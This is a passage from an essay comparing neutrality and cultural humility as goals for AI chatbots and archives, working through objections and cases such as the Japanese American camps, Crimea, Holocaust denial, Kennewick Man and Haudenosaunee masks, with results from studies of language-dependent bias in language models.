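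Greene also doubts that people can agree on who is powerful. Many white Christian men in the United States, he writes, "feel keenly that they have been radically disempowered". He does not share their view, but an archivist who did would document them first, citing the same duty of justice. Verne Harris, a South African archivist who defends the duty, conceded that giving up impartiality opens the door to "any and every political agenda" and that he could not see how to avoid the danger.

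In 2020 the website New Discourses, which is hostile to social justice theory, criticised cultural humility as a demand that dominant groups recognise their privilege and listen more to oppressed ones. It granted that the underlying idea may have a point, and that professionals who listen across cultures will miss fewer important cues, but argued that this gets lost in theorising about race. Shepherd adds that patients from cultures with a strong sense of rank may think a doctor who plays down his authority is incompetent. Some of the people the full reading is meant to help may therefore not want what it offers.

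Critics who see a political programme in cultural humility can cite Zhang and Lu, who want to rebuild AI alignment around solidarity between people who share exposure to "exploitation, extraction, and epistemic marginalization". Many users would consider that political, whether or not they agreed with it.

One defence comes from Caswell (2013), who argues in *Not Just Between Us* that everyone has a duty to work towards a more just society, archivists with archival skills and doctors with medical ones. She also denies that records are innocent by-products of events. At Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, American soldiers staged the torture of detainees for the camera, so the photographs were part of the abuse. Greene replied that one example cannot show that all records are instruments of power. He is right, but the example is still a useful warning for AI captions, because a caption that lists only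 what is visible in such a photograph leaves out why somebody took it.

Ramirez (2015), in *Being Assumed Not to Be*, connects resistance like Greene's to unexamined assumptions about race in the profession. That may explain why some archivists resist, but it does not explain how an archive can keep the trust of donors on both sides.

Randall Jimerson, the archivist whom Greene mainly criticised, gave the most helpful reply. In *Archivists and Social Responsibility* (2013), he agreed that nobody can demand a commitment to social justice from individual archivists, who have to weigh their own consciences and their employers' needs. Leaving the choice to individuals works for a profession, because thousands of archivists will choose differently, but it works badly for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because one company makes the choice for all of them.

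The objection is therefore strong against building the full reading into a general chatbot. It is much weaker against a community archive, or a museum that announces such a mission and applies it to its own collection, because people who dislike that mission can look elsewhere. Defenders can fairly add that leaving an unequal record alone also has political effects. That gives a developer a reason to say who wrote the documents, which hardly anyone would call partisan, but not a reason to decide for users how society should distribute power.

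### Disclaimers and token consultation

Some people who like the idea of cultural humility expect institutions to fake it:

1. It costs less to publish a disclaimer or hold a meeting than to change a system.
2. Outsiders notice the disclaimer or the meeting more easily than they notice a change.
3. Institutions under pressure will therefore tend to supply disclaimers and meetings.
4. Users will get humble language, and the people described will get no more influence than before.

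Health care gives reason to take this concern seriously. One therapist told Bauer and colleagues that the training at several agencies was "performative" and avoided difficult conversations. Another said that her agency would be happy for her to learn more about cultural humility but wouldn't pay for it or reduce her workload. Shepherd suspects that some organisations use workshops just to meet a requirement or to protect themselves from lawsuits.

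Even sincere efforts at cultural humility tend to drift towards the easier parts. Corrigan and Kearney admit that their medical school has concentrated on students' self-reflection and dealings with patients, and has done less about the institution itself. First-year students rated the importance of cultural humility at 4.83 out of 5. An optional third-year session drew so few students that only four filled in its survey, which focused on power.

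AI companies already involve many people without giving them authority. Zhang and Lu cite reports that contractors in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for evaluating content, some of it violent, to make AI systems safer. These workers influence what a model will say, but they don't write the rules they apply. If a museum invited descendants to comment without pay and then ignored them, they would have even less than these workers, because they would get neither money nor influence.

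The remedy for token consultation is to check what the advisers changed. A museum could publish every suggestion from its advisers, what it did about each, and why it rejected some. It could still pad the list with trivial changes such as spelling corrections, so readers should look for suggestions that the staff opposed but adopted anyway.

Chatbot users will meet this problem most often as constant hedging. Suppose 20 out of 100 questions about the colony involve a real dispute. If the chatbot adds "accounts differ" to every answer, readers learn nothing from the phrase, because the chance of a real dispute is still 20%. If it adds the phrase to 18 of the disputed answers and only 4 of the others, an answer with the phrase has an 82% chance of involving a real dispute. Asking for more doubt can also reduce accuracy, as it did in Sun and colleagues' tests.

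Hedging can be unfair as well as useless. If a chatbot reports the officials' account as fact but adds "according to the petitioners" to everything in the petitions, it favours the officials. Developers could catch this by counting the caveats attached to each side's claims and comparing the counts with the evidence. They could also require a stated reason for every caveat, such as a missing register or a disputed translation, and delete caveats without one.

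### How the objections affect the two readings

The objections do different amounts of damage to the modest reading and to the full one, which adds shared authority:

| Objection | Modest reading | Full reading |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Fails once the developer lists things to check | Partly succeeds, since "sharing power" can mean a meeting or a veto |
| Thin evidence | Succeeds as a reason to run trials | Succeeds, and matters more because sharing authority costs more |
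| Representation | Barely applies | Succeeds where the community has to make a single decision |
| Stereotyping | Fails unless the system guesses users' cultures | Partly succeeds if ethnicity decides who gets a say |
| Relativism | Fails | Fails if authority stops where the evidence is clear |
| Politics | Mostly fails, though some people will object if staff have to disclose their race | Succeeds against general chatbots, but much less against institutions with a stated mission |
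| Show without substance | Succeeds against disclaimers that change nothing | Succeeds against consultation without power, but a real veto is hard to fake |

The objections about representation and politics are the most serious for the full reading of cultural humility, and each makes the other worse. A developer who has chosen a community's spokespeople will struggle to convince its other members that the choice was not political, and will find it even harder to convince users who reject cultural humility altogether.

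## Cases where the two goals give different answers, and ways to combine them

Neutrality and cultural humility lead to the same answer on most questions about the past. For example, a user who asks when a war began should get the date under either goal. The goals are more likely to conflict on questions about names, borders, atrocities, origins and sacred objects.

### Internment or incarceration

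A neutral system can describe what happened to Japanese Americans in the Second World War while keeping the disputed nouns at a distance:

In 1942 the US government began forcing more than 110,000 Japanese Americans from their homes and holding them in camps. Many books call this internment, but survivors and Japanese American groups have objected to that word, and many prefer "incarceration".

A system built for cultural humility would use "incarceration" in its own voice, mention "internment" once so that readers can search older catalogues, and say whose advice it followed.

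The neutral answer works in a paragraph but not in a catalogue heading, which has room for only one noun. If the system picks the more common word, it keeps the official vocabulary of the 1940s only because people have repeated it for so long. The humble answer can make the survivors sound more united than they are. Tai cites "Concentration Camps, Not Relocation Centers", a 1976 conference paper by Sue Kunitomi Embrey, who had been held at the Manzanar camp, but not everyone who rejects the government's words has wanted the same replacement.

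Evidence can help settle whether to call the detention of Japanese Americans during World War II "internment" or "incarceration". In US law, internment means the wartime detention of foreign nationals, but about two-thirds of the people in the camps were American citizens. Accuracy alone is therefore a reason to choose "incarceration". Neutrality and cultural humility would still give different answers on "concentration camp", which some survivors prefer but many readers now associate with the Nazis.

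Humility helps much less when two peoples have a stake in a name. Iran calls the sea to its south the Persian Gulf, while Arab states mostly call it the Arabian Gulf. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether "the Persian Gulf" was the correct description. Eight answered yes and Mistral-7B answered no. A system that defers to the people concerned has to choose between them, so it seems better to give both names, as a neutral system would.

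### A disputed border

Spain controls Ceuta, a city on the North African coast that Morocco also claims. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) give the example of a model that assigned Ceuta to Spain in Spanish and English but to Morocco in Arabic. To measure how answers vary with language, they built BorderLines, which has 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories, each written in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all.

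Their measure of bias compares two percentages. Let C be how often a model names the country in control when the question is in that country's language, and N how often it does so in the other claimants' languages. The bias is (C − N) / N, so a model that gives the same answers in every language scores zero. Li and colleagues tried several instructions on GPT-4:

| Instruction | C | N | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
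| Pick the most likely country | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6% |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2% |
| Answer as a citizen of the claimant country | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8% |

The peacekeeper instruction, roughly an instruction to be neutral, halved the bias. But where no single country was clearly in control, it lowered the consistency of GPT-4's answers across languages from 65.6% to 56.3%. It also made the answers inconsistent for the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian. With the plain instruction, GPT-4 answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic. The peacekeeper instruction changed only the Arabic answer, to "Syria".

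That version of GPT-4 is out of date, but newer models also give different answers in different languages. Alali and colleagues tested seven disputes between countries with different languages. They could use only seven models for this part, and the models switched sides between the two languages in 36.7% of cases, probably 18 out of 49. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claims in the Aegean when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

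The study also reports that models almost always take a side, which is less surprising given that many of the prompts asked which side was justified and ended with the two countries' names in brackets. Only o3-mini stayed neutral on Kashmir when asked directly, and it took a side under all four other prompting methods.

The broadest recent test covers the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements. He asked in 112 languages, ten times each, and subtracted average agreement with the Ukrainian side from average agreement with the Russian side. The result leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts:

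| Language | Balance (−100 = fully pro-Ukrainian) |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

Countries whose languages produced more pro-Russian answers also tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid. Chupilkin suspects that wartime propaganda has entered the training data, but he did not trace any of it. Part of the pattern could also arise without propaganda, if a model hedges more in languages it handles badly. For example, its agreement with the two sides might move from 20 and 80 to 35 and 65, which would shrink the balance from −60 to −30.

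A balance of zero would not necessarily be neutral either, because some of the statements concern facts and law, and one side may have a stronger case on those. The 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian is easier to criticise, because the right balance, whatever it is, should not depend on the language of the question.

Consistency is not enough for neutrality, though. In Alali and colleagues' study, DeepSeek never abandoned its support for the Chinese government on Tibet or the South China Sea. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that answers to simple factual questions mostly followed the language of the question, while answers about disputes increasingly followed the country where the model was made. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten prompts about Taiwan to 17 models in English and Chinese. Qwen3 Max, a Chinese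 model, was perfectly consistent, scoring 0 out of 10 in both languages. Several Western models scored lower in Chinese than in English. This drop does not look like sensitivity to the people most likely to ask, because the Chinese prompts used traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan.

The best neutral answer separates control, recognition and argument, which the multiple-choice tests run together. For Crimea it might read:

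> Russia has controlled Crimea since it annexed the peninsula in 2014. The UN General Assembly regards Crimea as part of Ukraine. Russia says residents voted to join it. Ukraine says the vote was illegitimate because Russian troops were present.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that Russian outlets report 96–97% support for "reunification", while Ukrainian ones call the same event an "illegitimate annexation". Russian officials would presumably also object to "annexed" in the neutral answer, but the word is defensible because it describes what Russia did, whereas "reunification" implies that Russia had a right to do it.

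A humble answer would add the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin deported in 1944 and whose main representative body opposed Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea. A neutral answer that balances the two governments' positions leaves them out, which is a real weakness. But the full reading of cultural humility is hard to apply here, because it would give residents a say and they cannot speak freely under an occupying army. The reported 96–97% vote for joining Russia is itself supposed to show what the community wants.

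Li and colleagues accept that users may want answers about cultural norms adapted to their culture, but think adapting them is less desirable for territorial facts. That seems right, because a Russian and a Ukrainian who ask who controls Crimea need the same answer, even if they would describe how it happened in different words.

### A documented atrocity and its denial

Both goals should produce the same core answer about the Holocaust, which is that Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews and that people who deny this are wrong. Under due weight, a system gives denial no space as an account of what happened, though it can explain what deniers claim and why it is false. A humble answer would also include survivors' own accounts.

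This matters because many people now ask chatbots about history. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 18.6% of American and 12.7% of German respondents had used chatbots for information about the Holocaust. Makhortykh warns of "routine Holocaust distortion", in which a chatbot gives a false or misleading answer to an ordinary question without being asked to.

Outright denial seems to be rare when nobody asks for it. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* sorted the failures of five small and medium-sized models by type. Of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, 54.5% softened or left out the worst facts, 28.5% treated the factual and revisionist accounts as equally valid (false balance), and only 0.8% endorsed the revisionist account. Grok-3-mini failed least often, on 10.6% of prompts, but 44.7% of its failures, or roughly one in 20 of all its answers, were false balance.

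A developer who misunderstands neutrality could easily encourage both common failures, since "population displacement" sounds calmer than "genocide" and presenting two sides sounds fairer than presenting one. In the same tests, fact checks and structured records were among the most accurate formats. A museum could therefore have a model fill in a structured record first and write the label from that, though this would need testing.

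Neutrality can require a model to argue either side on request, and under Forum AI's standards a model that refuses has failed. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, rewards some refusals. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* describes an ADL test in which researchers asked models to summarise an article denying the Holocaust and supply talking points for it, and scored them higher if they refused and explained why. On the ADL's full index, which covers much more than denial, Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57 and Grok 21. The ADL's rule is better for this request, so a neutral system needs an exception for claims that the evidence has refuted. A student who has to rebut deniers still needs to know their arguments, and a model can supply those along with the rebuttals.

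Language changes answers here too. In March 2026 the ADL put questions about antisemitism and that year's war with Iran to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian. According to ADL's *Lost in Translation*, every model was less willing to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. One question used a Persian adjective meaning "Jewlike", a common insult. Gemini identified it as an antisemitic trope in English but mostly discussed geopolitics in Persian. (The ADL reports 800 answers, but eight prompts asked ten times of four models in two languages would give only 640.)

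The ADL sensibly separates two kinds of gap between English and Persian answers. Some Persian answers followed the way Persian speakers ordinarily use a word, and reasonable people can disagree about how much a model should comment on that. Others were worse than their English counterparts. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian, and some Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical after it had begun. Cultural humility may justify some of the differences in word use, but it doesn't excuse missing links or outdated information.

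The insult also complicates the idea that communities should choose their own words. Persian speakers use the adjective, but it describes Jews, so Jews have the better claim to say whether it is offensive. The ADL admits that it applied "a Western framework" and had native speakers review its prompts and findings, the kind of disclosure the modest reading requires.

A chatbot's moral language about the same events can vary with the language it answers in. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) tested older chatbots on wartime atrocities in Ukraine. More than 80% of Bard's English answers about specific atrocities against Poles included moralising statements, about four times as many as in Russian. Bing Chat moralised in more than 60% of its Ukrainian answers about atrocities against Ukrainians and in none of its English ones. In *Misinformation in Chatbot Responses about the Holocaust and Ukraine*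 (2026), his notes on a related conference talk, Bruns reports that Bard invented details in more than half its answers. These figures date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current products, but the same test would still be worth running because a system that condemns a massacre in one language should condemn it in the others.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) uses a similar method on two countries. In one example, a model gave a legal analysis of the abuse of children in a conflict, once with Azerbaijan as the aggressor and once with Armenia. It considered genocide only when Azerbaijan was the aggressor. If the prompts describe the same acts, the model should at least consider the same laws, even though someone might defend the difference by citing the genocide of Armenians in 1915.

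A neutral answer can get every fact right and still lose what a witness was trying to convey. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* reports that a historian, Burzlaff, studied ChatGPT's retellings of survivors' testimonies recorded in 1995 and found that they left out how much the survivors had suffered emotionally. Quoting the survivors directly would be more faithful than any retelling, and a defender of neutrality would have no reason to object because it would not favour a side.

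### An origin account and an archaeological one

In 1996 two students found a skeleton beside the Columbia River near Kennewick, Washington. Scientists called it Kennewick Man and dated it to about 8,500 years ago. The Umatilla and other tribes called him the Ancient One and wanted to bury him as an ancestor. Armand Minthorn, a Umatilla religious leader, wrote that his people had lived there since the beginning of time, according to their oral histories. He rejected the scientists' view that his people had migrated from another continent.

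If someone asks a chatbot where the Umatilla came from, a neutral answer would give two accounts and say who holds each. Archaeologists and geneticists trace the ancestors of Native Americans to people who came from Asia more than 15,000 years ago. Umatilla tradition holds that the people have always been there. This answer is fair to both sides, but a reader could think that scientists are debating two equally supported positions.

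A humble answer might start with the Umatilla account, in words the tribe has published, and avoid calling it a myth. It would then give the archaeological account and the evidence for the migration without weakening them, state that the two accounts conflict, and explain what the tribe's account means to those who hold it. For some people, the tribe's account may be about identity rather than migration, but Minthorn explicitly denied the migration, so reinterpreting his statement to remove the conflict would be polite but not humble.

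Some scientists had thought the skeleton's skull looked unlike those of modern Native Americans, but a 2015 DNA study found that the man was more closely related to modern Native Americans than to any other living people. The study supported the tribes' claim to be his relatives, though it did not confirm that their ancestors had always lived there. The tribes buried him in 2017. A chatbot that had presented the doubts about his ancestry as settled science would have been wrong.

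Few studies seem to have tested how models handle conflicts between origin accounts and archaeology. The closest evidence concerns disputes over historical credit. *Same question, different history* (2026) coded 75,896 answers from 11 models. Of those answers, 60.5% presented the credit as fully contested, 34.9% named a main claimant and at least one rival, and 4.6% left out every rival. The language of the question again affected which claimant the answers emphasized. These figures are encouraging because rival claims to credit can all be partly true. But a model could mislead readers if it also described a sound radiocarbon date as "contested" just because someone disagrees with it.

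### Material that a community does not want shown

The Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of six Native nations also known as the Iroquois, use carved masks in healing ceremonies. Their Grand Council has asked museums not to exhibit the masks, and it objects to outsiders interpreting the medicine societies that use them. Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot what the masks look like, and the chatbot can draw on an old catalogue with photographs and long descriptions of several of them.

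A neutral system would describe them as it describes every other object and mention the Council's objection. This is the weakest neutral answer of the five, because the description gives the user what the Council wanted to withhold. The system could instead follow a general rule, such as withholding ceremonial material whenever the community concerned asks, but that rule would need a limit. The Church of Scientology also restricts some of its scriptures, and journalists have described them anyway because they thought the public should know what the church teaches.

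The humble answer would leave out the image and the description, explain that the Council has asked for this, and direct the visitor to anything the Haudenosaunee have chosen to publish about themselves. Hiding everything would go too far. The museum should still say that it holds the masks, when it acquired them and from whom, because a community that wants its property back needs this information. Withholding it in the name of respect would mainly protect the museum.

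Withholding also achieves less than it appears to. If photographs of the masks are in old books and online, a general chatbot may already have learned from them. US museums need consent to exhibit some sacred items, but those rules do not apply to chatbot companies. Refusing is still worthwhile because the museum controls its own records, which are often the most detailed source.

The full reading of cultural humility helps distinguish the masks from the scriptures, because on that reading it matters who has power over whom. Collectors took many sacred objects from Native communities that could do little to stop them. A large organisation that wants to avoid public criticism is in a different position. Many cases will be less clear than these, and a chatbot should not decide them by itself in the middle of a conversation.

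### Sorting the cases by kind of dispute

A natural hypothesis is that neutrality suits disputes over values, humility suits disputes over names and authority, and evidence settles disputes over facts whichever goal a developer prefers. The cases support it in part:

| Case | Main kind of dispute | What helps most | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese American camps | Name | Humility | "Internment" is also legally inaccurate for most of the people held |
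| Persian Gulf | Name | Neutrality | Two peoples have a stake in it |
| Crimea | Facts and values | Evidence on control, neutrality on the arguments | A balance between two states omits the Tatars |
| Holocaust | Facts | Evidence | Survivors' testimony can get lost |
| The Ancient One | Facts and authority | Evidence and humility | DNA evidence bore on who could bury him |
| Medicine masks | Authority | Humility | Powerful groups can make similar requests |

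None of the cases is purely about values, so they test the part of the hypothesis about values least. One of Chupilkin's statements concerns whether Western sanctions against Russia are justified, and a neutral answer that sets out the arguments on both sides seems right for it. Stray and colleagues' survey supports this, since people on opposing sides often approved of the same balanced answer. But neutrality suits a value question only while informed people still disagree about it, which rules out questions such as whether slavery was wrong.

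The rule about names needs the most revision. Humility works well when one group has a name that others gave it, as with Maris's portrait or the camps. It gives no clear answer when two groups want different names for a place they share. Some names also imply factual claims. Whether a massacre was a genocide depends partly on what the killers intended, so neither the victims' descendants nor the government that denies it can settle the question alone.

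Evidence can also help settle questions of authority. The DNA study considerably strengthened the tribes' claim to bury the Ancient One, though it was not decisive by itself.

The hypothesis is therefore a reasonable default for individual claims but not for whole topics, because a single answer can mix several kinds of claim. An answer about Crimea can contain a fact (who controls it), a name ("annexation"), a value judgement (whether sanctions are fair) and a question of authority (who speaks for the Tatars).

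### A different goal for each kind of dispute

The most direct way to combine the goals is to have a system identify the kind of dispute and apply the rule for that kind. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of open models built mainly for Arabic, takes a similar approach in the instructions its developers used to generate training examples. Under these instructions, the model should be balanced on disputes over sovereignty, avoid charged framing and "fairly represent the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims". On social inequality, it should validate marginalised perspectives "if supported by data".

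The second instruction is a good summary of humility limited by evidence. The first is riskier because it refers to "the country", and a border dispute involves at least two. A model that represents only one country's claims fairly is not balanced.

Sorting also introduces errors. If a system sorts each claim correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of correctly sorting all five claims in a five-claim answer. Treating a death toll as a value question is worse than treating a settled name as disputed, because the first mistake would produce false balance and the second would only make the answer longer. A developer should therefore check for factual claims first and apply the other rules to the rest.

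People will also disagree about which kind of dispute a case is. Deniers, for example, present a question of fact as a matter of opinion, and a government may present a question of authority as a technical matter for its museums. The rules for sorting disputes need to be public for the same reason as any other rule of neutrality.

### Neutral wording over parallel descriptions

In a second design, the museum keeps the disagreement in its records as parallel descriptions, as in the record for Maris's portrait, and only the chatbot's answer is neutrally worded. The answer is a short summary that lets users open those descriptions. Communities could write and revise their own entries, and the summary would apply the same rule to everyone. The people who build the record would then be mainly responsible for humility, while the system that summarises it would mainly need to be neutral.

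Researchers have built some parts of a combined approach. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) extends BorderLines by linking its questions to passages from 905 Wikipedia articles in several languages, each marked for relevance and for the territorial viewpoint it supports. A system could use these labels to check that it has retrieved passages supporting both sides before it answers. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) has a model weigh opposing arguments from the passages it retrieves, and tests this on 60 BorderLines questions. But the test measures how often the answer matches the country in control, so a system could get a perfect score by always naming that country, without giving a fair account of the dispute.

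This design could also reduce the differences between answers in different languages. The system could draft every answer from the same record and then translate it, so that Ukrainian and Russian users get the same facts. Names could still follow local usage. For example, a Persian answer might use the Persian name for the Gulf and an Arabic answer the Arabic one, with the other name in brackets at first mention. The museum would have to check the translations, because a human or machine translator can bring back the slant that the shared record was meant to remove.

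An instruction to be fair is a poor substitute for such a record. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models neutral descriptions of historical events together with conflicting American, British, Soviet and Chinese views. The models favoured some countries' accounts, and simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect.

The design fails for the medicine masks because even a neutral summary of restricted descriptions reveals their content. The museum has to apply the restriction before the chatbot retrieves anything. The design also depends on someone adding the community's account to the record. If the record contains only the official account, the summary will present only that account, even if its tone is neutral.

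### Variety in place of neutrality

Dutch libraries face a choice between neutrality and variety. Under its AI principles, as Huang and Liem reported them in 2022, the national library should not steer readers, but pluriformity, or variety, is one of the five values in the 2015 library law. These goals can conflict within the national library itself, because the law also makes it responsible for the country's online public library.

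They conflict less than Huang and Liem suggest. Suppose a reader has borrowed ten books about a colonial revolt, eight that take the officials' side and two that take the petitioners'. The library's recommender could choose the next ten in three ways:

| Rule | Officials' side | Petitioners' side |
|---|---|---|
| Always suggest the most likely kind of book | 10 | 0 |
| Match the reader's past choices | 8 | 2 |
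| Aim for variety | 5 | 5 |

Suggesting only the kind of book a reader is most likely to choose violates both pluriformity and neutrality. It narrows the range of views, and it steers the reader, who chose the petitioners' side a fifth of the time without help. The two principles differ only on whether to offer more than two books from that side.

The library could handle that disagreement by showing two lists, one based on the reader's past choices and the other clearly labelled as offering different perspectives on the same subject. Readers could hide the second list. This seems better than quietly mixing unfamiliar books into a list presented as the reader's taste, because it respects readers' choices and still makes the alternatives easy to find. The library would also learn whether anyone wants the variety.

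Pluriformity needs a limit, and the law provides one by including reliability among its five values. A library's recommender therefore need not offer Holocaust denial to someone who has just borrowed a survivor's memoir. Someone still has to decide which perspectives count as different. If a recommender sorts perspectives only into "officials" and "petitioners", it will never suggest a book about the women who took no part in the revolt but lost their homes in it.

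Variety suits libraries better than chatbots, because readers can see that a book list includes different authors, whereas a chatbot has to fit the variety into one answer. Leaving variety to competition between chatbots is worse still, because most people probably ask only one and so wouldn't see the disagreement. When Alali and colleagues asked nine models about Xinjiang, DeepSeek answered that allegations of human rights abuses there were unfounded, while the other eight answered that China was violating human rights.
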